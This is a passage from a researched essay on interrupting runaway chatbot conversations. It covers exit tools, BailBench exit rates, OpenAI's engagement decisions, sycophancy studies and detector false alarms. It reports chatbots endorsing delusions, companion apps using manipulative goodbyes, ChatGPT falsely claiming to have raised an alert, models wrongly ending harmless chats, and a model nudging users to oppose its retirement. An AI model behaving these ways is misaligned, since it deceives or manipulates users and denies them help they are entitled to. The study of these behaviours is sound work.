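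The rules also had an abrupt effect on adults. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, shut down their user-made characters around 15 July 2026, after about ten days' notice. Just Security describes users mourning characters modelled on dead relatives, and others angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years. But smaller apps continued to offer similar characters, and Doubao's owner directed its users to Maoxiang, where they could start again.

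## Letting the model end the conversation

Reminders let the user decide when to stop, and caps end the conversation at a fixed time or count. An exit tool lets the model decide, and the model can consider the conversation's content. It could let a novelist carry on for hours but end a conversation about a secret mission early. The best-known exit tool, however, has a different purpose.

### Anthropic's exit tool

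The main description is Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), a post from 15 August. The company gave the tool to those two models in its consumer chat products. Claude may end a conversation in two situations:

- The user persists with harmful or abusive requests, several attempts at redirection have failed, and there is no longer any hope of a productive exchange.
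- The user explicitly asks Claude to end the chat.

Anthropic directs Claude not to use its tool for ending conversations when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The instructions given to the model seem to go further. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that these instructions rule out the tool in any potential case of self-harm, suicide, violence or mental health crisis, and require Claude to warn the user before using it.

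Anthropic built the tool mainly as a precaution, in case Claude has welfare that abusive conversations could harm, though the company says it is highly uncertain about this. Anthropic's post mentions the tool's wider relevance to safety but not delusions, although VICE introduced the tool as an answer to "AI psychosis".

Most delusional spirals would not meet these conditions. The user is usually friendly and may never ask for anything that looks harmful. If the delusion turns into a crisis, the instructions forbid the model from leaving the conversation. Under these rules, a model would probably never have ended a conversation like Allan Brooks's.

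Even hostile users may rarely see Claude end a conversation. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes its reporter's unsuccessful attempt to provoke Claude into ending one.

### What the user can do next

After the model ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it but can start another immediately. They can also edit an earlier message to continue in a new branch, which Anthropic allows so that people don't lose long-running conversations. The user's choice determines what text the model receives next.

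| User's next step | What the model then reads | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a new chat | The new message and any stored memory | Context reset |
| Edits their latest message | Everything before that message | A pause of a few seconds |
| Edits a message from halfway through | The first half of the conversation | Partial cut |
| Pastes the transcript into another chatbot | The old conversation, as part of the user's message | A new model with most of the old context |

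Editing the latest message would leave nearly all of a chatbot's endorsements in the conversation. If the user edits a message from before Claude's warning, the new branch also won't include the warning. An exit tool for delusional spirals would need to restrict editing or carry a short, neutral note into the new branch.

### Earlier and later exit tools

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations. Ensign and colleagues describe two triggers: an automated classifier, and an instruction telling the model to stop responding when in a confrontation with the user. Users complained that Bing Chat ended conversations too often, probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies.

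In Auren/Seren, a subscription app for personal growth built on Claude, the model can block users and sets the length of each block, from a temporary timeout to a permanent ban. Permanent bans mostly follow abuse or serious violations of the terms of service.

It is unclear how widely companies have adopted exit tools since August 2025. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious* reports that a second major company had promised one. In 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* still listed the ability to end conversations among Claude's features. But *Model Welfare*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model asked for such a tool in interviews. This suggests it didn't have one in those interviews, so availability may vary between models and products.

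### When models choose to leave

Ensign and colleagues studied this choice, which they call bailing, with three methods:

1. The model can call a tool.
2. The model can write a set phrase, SWITCHCONVERSATION.
3. After each reply, the program inserts a question asking whether the model wants to continue, then deletes the question and the answer.

In all three, the researchers told the model that its choice would not affect the current conversation, so the results show what models choose when leaving has no consequences for the user.

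Three open models responded to every user message in real conversations from two public collections. They left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think the true range is about 0.06% to 7%, because models left up to four times as often when a different model had written the earlier replies, and because many of the exits under the third method were mistakes.

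Of 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B favoured leaving when asked, 1,852 (22%) were misunderstandings. In some, the user had been asking for translations or rewording, and the model treated the exit question as more text to translate or reword. In others, it took the question for a document the user had forgotten to attach. Asking the model to reason and then confirm its choice caught only 166 of these errors, so asking the same model again with the same context is a weak safeguard.

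Ensign and colleagues compiled a list of triggers from the real conversations and wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single-message prompts. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because 1,460 of the prompts are requests related to harm.

Some of the other triggers resemble messages in delusional spirals. They include offers to rescue the model from its developer, claims that it sounds sad, and rumours that the company will shut it down. But BailBench presents each as the first message of a conversation, whereas in a spiral an offer of rescue may come after the user and the model have spent weeks building the story together. The study hardly tested long conversations outside the two public collections.

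### Leaving the wrong conversations

Models also left conversations that they should have continued. Capital letters, mental health concerns or a discussion of writer's block could prompt a model to leave, and Qwen's output described such emotional subjects as difficult for it to handle. Ensign and colleagues warn that leaving when someone mentions an unpleasant bodily function could make that person feel ashamed of it.

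Qwen sometimes ended the conversation after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, giving the reason that this would prevent further misinformation. In a delusional spiral, this would be a particularly bad time to leave, because the chatbot could otherwise tell the user which of its earlier claims to disregard.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reuses BailBench and adds 59 innocuous prompts to check for wrongful exits. Running each one ten times gives 590 harmless conversations. Even if a model left none of them, its true rate of wrongful exits could be as high as about 0.5%. A chatbot that has a million harmless conversations a day could wrongly end up to about 5,000 of them at that rate.

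When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with 850 simulated users before release, Claude most often ended conversations involving harmful requests, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often ended those about coding, legal advice or explanations of concepts. In one example, it left after the user's second insult. The rule for the released tool is stricter and requires several failed attempts at redirection first.

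Another weakness of a tool that relies on aversion is that the model may not end conversations it appears to enjoy. Anthropic also screened 250,000 conversations from early testing for signs that Claude was distressed or extremely happy. Repeated requests for harmful content were the most common cause of apparent distress. Apparent happiness often came from creative collaboration and philosophical exchanges about consciousness, including some in which the user recognised Claude as a conscious being.

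A model's apparent distress, whatever it means, is a poor signal for ending a delusional spiral. If the model decides whether to leave based on that distress, it is least likely to leave when a user joyfully declares that it is alive.

### Two copies with the option to stop

When copies of Claude Opus 4 left their conversations after about seven turns, the drift had already begun. They had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but had not yet reached the spiritual state.

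A cap of seven turns would have stopped the copies at about the same point, so the result doesn't show that they detected a problem. Having the option to leave may also have changed the conversation. Ensign and colleagues suggest that a model with an exit tool in its instructions may interpret the tool as a cue to leave and so steer the conversation towards an end. That would weaken the loop from the first turn, whereas a cap only shortens it.

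Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving agents the exit tool but continuing the conversation after one uses it. If the agents then drifted as usual, the tool would only have shortened the loop.

Agents with a task can follow a more specific rule. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, a model playing a caller hangs up when the agent has completed the request or transferred the call, or when at least five turns pass without progress. A similar rule might have ended the overnight chats between Anthropic's shop agents. But the model still has to judge what counts as progress, and agents that praise each other's insights may count that as progress. A program could check something more concrete, such as whether an order, a file or a test result has changed.

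Developers can also train a model to end a conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) uses real conversations to train models to imitate users, including their decisions to end the conversation. Good examples of ending a delusional spiral would be harder to find, because the logs mostly show both sides continuing.

### Hanging up on someone in distress

The argument for ending a spiraling conversation is that every further reply can make it worse. In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Wong cites a lawsuit against OpenAI that describes a chatbot answering 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes. Few friends could reply that often for two days, and most would have become worried.

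Others worry that ending a conversation suddenly could harm the user. In MIT Technology Review's *Why AI should be able to "hang up" on you* (2025), Giada Pistilli, chief ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, warned that stopping a conversation can be dangerous if the user has become dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI told the magazine that experts had advised it to consider that continuing to talk might be better than cutting someone off.

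There is some evidence that people grieve for a lost chatbot. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, some users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual and mourned it. That change was permanent, however, and ending a conversation may hurt less if the user can start a new one a minute later.

A user's earlier relationship with a chatbot probably affects how an ending feels. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people seeking mental health support from chatbots, found that the experience of a refusal begins before the conversation and changes as the conversation goes on. A closing message may therefore hurt more if the chatbot has spent weeks promising never to leave, which is one more reason to train chatbots not to profess attachment.

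NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious her distress was. Ending the chats would have cut off the only party she had told, but continuing them did not bring in anyone else. Her case did not involve a delusion, but it supports involving another person more than it supports either ending or continuing the chats.

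Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that some people turn to chatbots because they feel they are a burden to others. A chatbot that abruptly ended the conversation could reinforce that feeling.

The reason users are given for the ending also matters. The Intrinsic Perspective's essay argues that AI that seems conscious could itself trigger delusions. A notice that the model has decided to leave could suggest that it has feelings and wishes. Attributing the decision to the company's safety rules would at least not support the idea that the chatbot is a person.

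### Staying, withdrawing or handing over

Clinical guidance advises acknowledging a person's distress without endorsing the delusion. A chatbot that can do this reliably has less need to end the conversation, but the replay tests showed that many can't. No trial has compared people whose chatbot continued in this way with people whose chatbot ended the conversation.

The model could also withdraw gradually instead of ending the conversation at once. Ensign and colleagues suggest short timeouts that grow longer if the problem continues. They also propose letting the model decline to reply without closing the chat, so that it can respond again when the user calms down or changes the subject. If the user has a delusion, a chatbot could first stop the role-play or the work on the supposed discovery while still helping with ordinary tasks. A timeout, like a daily cap, would work better with a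 context reset.

Handing the conversation to a person deals with more of the problem than ending it, because someone can keep talking to the user after the chatbot stops. The researchers quoted by Stanford HAI want lawmakers to set standards for flagging sensitive conversations and clear rules for escalating a crisis when a user shows signs of self-harm or violence. A delusion may seriously damage someone's work, savings or family before those signs appear.

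Staffing would also be a problem. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. NPR calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Talking to each of them for 20 minutes would take 450,000 hours a week, or 15,000 staff working 30 hours each. Users in delusional spirals without suicidal intent would add to that workload. Companies would therefore have to choose which users to hand over to staff, and the wait could feel like abandonment.

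### Judging the loop from inside

An exit tool relies on the judgement of a model whose context contains everything that has gone wrong. Suppose a conversation's intensity starts at 1 and rises by 10% a turn. An outside program with a fixed limit of 2 would stop it after eight turns. A model that treats recent turns as normal might stop only when the latest turn is twice as intense as the average of the previous five. With 10% growth, the latest turn is always about 1.3 times that average, so the model would never stop, however extreme the conversation became.

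Some real models do recognize delusions. In Nicholls and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective as Lee's delusion developed. But an exit tool would do little for a model like OLMo-3-7B, which missed most of the delusional turns in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations.

Asking a model directly whether to continue can sometimes bring out a judgement that doesn't show in its replies. Ensign and colleagues gave two Qwen models jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. In up to 34% of cases, the models chose to leave without refusing the request, compared with 0% to 2% without a jailbreak. The jailbreak text itself may have prompted the exits. A program that regularly asks the model whether to continue may still catch problems that the model would otherwise go along with. It also doesn't depend on the model using a tool described hundreds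 of messages earlier, but it costs more to run and produced the mistaken exits described above.

A separate system can make the judgement without relying on the chatbot. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the Brooks transcripts. ChatGPT had falsely assured Brooks that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert. The warning signs were detectable in the text, but this later analysis doesn't show whether any such tool was running during the conversations, or how often it would flag harmless conversations.

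A judge outside the conversation can still fail to end it if the judge has the same inclinations as the chatbot. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to interpret transcripts in which copies of it had drifted into spiritual language, after explaining the experiment. Claude described the exchanges as joyful and concluded that they should continue. An outside trigger therefore needs an independent standard, such as a written rule, a measured limit or a different model that has passed tests on such transcripts.

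The trigger will still make mistakes, so a system should wait for repeated flags before it shows a warning, hands the conversation over or ends it. A company can check a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations to see how often the trigger is wrong. An exit tool needs the same check, because a model that fails to leave a runaway conversation produces no signal that anything went wrong.

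## Engagement incentives and the objection from paternalism

Circuit breakers annoy customers when they interrupt by mistake, and may annoy them more when they work as intended, because people in a delusional spiral usually want to carry on. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep these measures weak. A moral argument for weak measures is that most users are adults who have chosen to talk to a chatbot.

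### Whether people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined being the narrator of a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be wrong, then read an AI's reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a modified GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that took their side or one that took the opposite side. The table shows how average ratings differed among people whose AI took their side.

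| Rating | After reading a reply | After a live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

In the live chats, the researchers instructed the unflattering version to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares flattery with criticism, and a more balanced chatbot might lose less goodwill. The researchers also only asked participants whether they would use the AI again, and did not track whether they did.

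People in both groups described their AI as objective or fair about equally often. Many of those who received flattery apparently took it for an impartial opinion, so their high ratings don't show that they knowingly chose to be flattered.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

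People can approve of a chatbot less without spending less time with it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective AI an average satisfaction rating of 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and trusted it less. They had about as many exchanges with it (3.57 per discussion) as with the most sycophantic version (3.28). Discussions this short can't show who would come back the next day or stay for hours.

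### How users rate conversations that mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, used a model to check 1.5 million real Claude conversations for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

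The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so the user may have liked something else in it. People who leave ratings also may not be typical users.

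Some conversations contained evidence that harm had already happened. Users who had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it rated those conversations well below average, but users who had adopted a false belief rated theirs above average, and most still held the belief. A company can therefore use ratings to detect advice that users regret taking, but not delusions that they still believe.

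Sharma and colleagues tested whether this preference carried over to a standard Anthropic reward model. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected the replies that the model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore did not strongly favour such replies, but training with it would not remove them either.

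### What companion apps say at goodbye

Some apps discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested apps including Replika, Talkie and Character.AI, with GPT playing the user. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user said goodbye, for example with "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged more than a third of the companions' answers to this goodbye to be emotionally manipulative. One tactic was to imply that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

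In the same paper's experiments with American adults, manipulative farewells raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Participants kept engaging mainly out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, so extra minutes in an app are poor evidence that the user wanted to stay.

The audit doesn't show that any company wrote these farewells on purpose, since a model that plays an affectionate character could produce them without instructions. But the farewells could undo a break reminder. If the reminder persuades someone to say goodbye, the companion's reply is the next thing they read. Companies that add reminders should also test how the chatbot responds when a user says goodbye.

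### What OpenAI measured and what it decided

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the most detailed account of these incentives inside a company. The *New York Times* investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure. It was testing several candidate updates to GPT-4o on some users. People preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

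The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released the update anyway, then withdrew it within days. The company went back to the March version, although chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so engagement was not the only goal that competed with reducing flattery.

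The table combines this account with the dates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The last column is an inference.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Likely effect on runaway loops |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Released HH despite internal objections, then withdrew it | Stronger loops for a few days |
| Early August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 | Weaker loops |
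| Later in August 2025 | Restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests | Stronger loops for those who chose it |
| September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT might move emotional chats to another model | Weaker loops, if the other model was safer |
| October 2025 | Set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Weaker loops |

The October goal came with a "Code Orange" from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. That month Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again.

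The reporting gives no return rates from before and after the switch to GPT-5, so outsiders can't check Turley's claim. Public totals show that ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to more than 900 million a year later, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Less flattery did not prevent that growth, but the total might have risen faster without the change.

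Employees and documents support the claims that OpenAI released HH over internal objections and later set a growth target while worrying about its safer model. The claim that the target led OpenAI to weaken a safeguard is an inference. The investigation identifies no safeguard that the company withdrew to meet the target, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did far better than GPT-4o in Nicholls and colleagues' tests. OpenAI also says its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

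OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *Times* that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people also returned more often to HH, so a return rate can't distinguish usefulness from flattery. A company could check by asking users weeks later whether they were glad they had followed the chatbot's advice, although someone who still held a delusion would probably say yes.

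In about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, users seek advice about life, and nearly half of those conversations concern conflicts with other people, according to an internal document described in Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). According to the document, ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions and give firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a former partner will love them again. OpenAI replied that it had worked with mental health experts to build a test of such conversations. Anthropic said it had adjusted its newer models to stay neutral when giving relationship advice.

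Weak safeguards have also become more expensive. Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, and Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight US states are suing OpenAI. But lawsuits mostly follow visible disasters, so they give a company less reason to prevent a spiral that ends a friendship or wastes three weeks of someone's work.

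### The case against interrupting people

Critics can argue that circuit breakers are paternalistic, meaning that they restrict people's choices for their own good, and that adults should be as free to talk to a chatbot as they are to keep friends who flatter them, join strange religions or spend years on theories that lead nowhere. Most people who talk to a chatbot for hours are probably writing, studying, working or enjoying the company. An automated system that interrupts them will sometimes mistake imagination or grief for illness. The interruption then suggests to a healthy person that the chatbot's developer doubts their sanity, or cuts off a lonely person when they most want to talk.

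Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI employees had this argument in 2020, when they debated whether the companion app Replika should be able to use the company's technology. Some thought it was too risky for vulnerable people, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

The protests over GPT-4o show how some adults react when a company makes such a choice for them. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

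The way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered, as well as the loss itself. Among the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 51.6% also made demands about rights or fair treatment, compared with about 15% of the others. But 31 posts is a small sample, and people who feel strongly about their rights may be more likely to use words like "forced".

OpenAI gave the protesters more reasons to complain. Wu notes that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5. ChatGPT later began moving emotional conversations to another model, and it could do this partway through a chat, regardless of which model the user had selected. So a person who chose GPT-4o because it felt familiar could lose it in the middle of a difficult conversation.

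OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January, two weeks before it took effect. In the same post, the company promised fewer preachy replies and endorsed "treating adults like adults", although some users wanted to keep the model. Retiring it is compatible with that principle if the principle covers how adults use a product but does not oblige a company to keep every version available. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions.

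OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But it had restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the 0.1% is a share of all users, the share among those who could choose GPT-4o was higher, because most users could not.

The protests show that removing a chatbot can hurt people who don't appear to be delusional, and a company has to count that harm against removing one. They don't show how common these feelings were. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts and were all in English, and people may exaggerate grief or anger in public.

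### Sixteen false alarms for each true one

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people out of 800 million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would give these results:

| Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
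| 700 with possible signs | 630 | 70 |
| 999,300 without | 9,993 | 989,307 |

The detector flags about 16 unaffected users for each affected one, so only 6% of its flags are correct. Across 800 million users, it would wrongly flag about eight million people a week. It would probably flag some of the same people each time. For example, a novelist whose narrator believes he is a prophet could set off the detector every week while writing the book.

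A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same accuracy and independent errors, it would confirm 567 of the 630 affected users and only about 100 of the 9,993 others, so 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two models reading the same chapter would probably make the same mistake, so asking the user a short question, such as whether this is fiction, might add more information than a second model.

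A real detector could also be more specific than this one. A 1% false-positive rate would by itself have produced an estimate of about 1%. OpenAI's estimate was 0.07%, so its method must have had a much lower false-positive rate unless the company corrected for false positives. At a specificity of 99.94%, the numbers of true and false alarms would be roughly equal. Raising specificity usually lowers sensitivity, because a detector that requires stronger evidence misses more people.

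The 0.07% figure is uncertain. Nicholls and colleagues point out that the definitions behind such estimates are broad and that delusional beliefs also occur among people who don't use chatbots. The figure counts people who might benefit from help, whether or not ChatGPT made them ill.

Whether the company should act at a ratio of 16 to one depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an interruption helps one in ten of the affected users it reaches, the company would interrupt about 160 unaffected people for each person it helped. That may be acceptable if the chatbot only becomes more careful with its claims or shows a notice that takes two seconds to close. Locking 160 accounts or telephoning 160 families would be much harder to justify.

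Detection also intrudes on the privacy of people who are never flagged, because a program has to scan everyone's conversations. The researchers interviewed by Stanford HAI suggest detection filters but concede that privacy concerns could prevent their use. Scanning without storing the scores would be less intrusive, but the company could then no longer wait for several flags over several days before acting.

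### When judgement is impaired

Defenders of intervention can reply that a deluded person isn't making a free choice. John Stuart Mill, one of the best-known opponents of paternalism, allowed for this in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a passer-by may hold back a man who is about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows the bridge is dangerous, others may only warn him. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought.

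Allan Brooks's case fits this reasoning. He wanted to warn the authorities about a real danger but spent three weeks on a false one, so a correction would have served his own aims. Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that his position is common. People who had adopted false beliefs were satisfied with their conversations, but only because they thought those beliefs were true.

But Mill's passer-by can see the bridge, while a classifier has only text to go on. An unusual belief doesn't prove impaired judgement, and a company that assumes it does will also interrupt religious converts and amateur physicists. The company may then treat a user's objection as another symptom. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead users to oppose its own retirement. That may be true of some protesters, but if a company assumed it was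 true of all of them, no user could object successfully.

Impaired judgement is therefore a better reason for briefly interrupting someone to inform them than for imposing a lasting restriction. A chatbot could pause work on the supposed discovery, state which of its earlier claims nobody has verified and suggest who could check them. If the person understands this and still wants to continue, the case for stopping them is much weaker, unless someone is in immediate danger.

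### Limits that users choose

People can also consent to an interruption in advance, in which case it carries out their own decision. Some patients with bipolar disorder write instructions while they are well about how others should treat them during an episode. Similarly, a chatbot user could set the product to end any session after midnight, or to contact a named relative if the detector flags their conversations three days in a row.

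This would suit people who have already been through a spiral, such as members of the Human Line Project. It would miss many first episodes, because people with no history of delusions have little reason to prepare for one. The user must also be unable to cancel the instruction as soon as it takes effect. A 24-hour delay on cancellation would give them time to sleep and still let them change their mind. Accepting a company's terms of service is not this kind of consent, because few people read the terms and nobody can negotiate them.

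Ordinary limits on daily use are less demanding, and the phone studies suggest that people who ask for such limits cut down. But limits that users can raise at will mainly help with habits, because someone who believes the world depends on tonight's conversation will raise the limit.

A default limit with an opt-out reaches people who would never set one themselves, while letting anyone refuse it. But the people who most need the limit may be more likely to refuse it. Suppose half of the affected users in the detector example turn the protection off, but only 10% of the unaffected users do. The detector would then catch 315 affected users instead of 630, and it would flag about 29 unaffected users for each affected user it caught. Making opt-outs take effect the next day might reduce this imbalance by separating the decision from the conversation that prompted it.

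### Changing the chatbot instead of restricting the user

The objection applies mostly to measures that stop people from talking. If a company trains its chatbot not to endorse delusions, users can still talk for as long as they like and believe what they like. A friend who disagrees with someone isn't restricting them. Training the chatbot this way also avoids the 16 false alarms, because it doesn't depend on identifying who is ill.

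An intervention need not feel like rejection. When the safer models in Nicholls and colleagues' tests admitted their part in Lee's delusion, they often drew on the relationship built earlier in the conversation to make him less likely to feel betrayed. Lee was invented, so the tests can't show whether real users would accept this.

Users may also be able to keep much of the warmth they valued. Cheng and colleagues tested friendly and machine-like versions of the same replies and found that endorsing people's actions affected how far they thought they were in the right, but the friendly style didn't. This supports offering warmth as a setting, as OpenAI now does, while holding the chatbot's factual claims to the same standard in every setting.

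Warmth may be difficult to separate from sycophancy in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that making models warmer also made them more likely to affirm false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness. A company that offers a friendly mode should therefore run its delusion tests on that mode as well as the default one.

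The protests show that a change in conduct can still feel like a restriction, particularly when users lose the old version without notice. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Archives and ample notice add little risk. Optional access is riskier when the old model is GPT-4o, which endorsed delusions about 30 times as often as GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*. Carrying over a companion's name and tone would be safer than carrying over its transcripts, which could reintroduce the delusion.

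Complaints about Anthropic's long-conversation reminder showed that users notice a sudden change of tone even when a company hides the cause. A company that moves an emotional conversation to a different model should therefore tell users and explain why, even if some then object or leave.

### When the conversation is between agents

When both parties are AI agents, a circuit breaker doesn't override anyone's freedom, unless models turn out to have interests of their own. The remaining objection is about the operator's money and lost work. Mistaken stops still matter because an agent may be hours into a task, and a reset can destroy unsaved results.

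Runaway loops may be much more common among agents than psychosis is among users, in which case a larger share of the detector's stops would be correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agent runs get stuck and the operator uses a detector as accurate as the one above. It would stop 18 stuck runs and about 10 sound ones. If each stuck run would have wasted ten hours and each mistaken stop loses one, the operator saves 180 hours and loses about 10. Saving the agents' work regularly would further reduce the time lost to each mistaken stop. Operators can therefore justify interrupting agents on much weaker evidence than they would need to interrupt a person.

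A company that sells tokens has less reason to stop a useless conversation than an operator who pays for every token. But the operator can usually see the bill and the lack of results, whereas a person in a delusional spiral may see every extra hour as progress.
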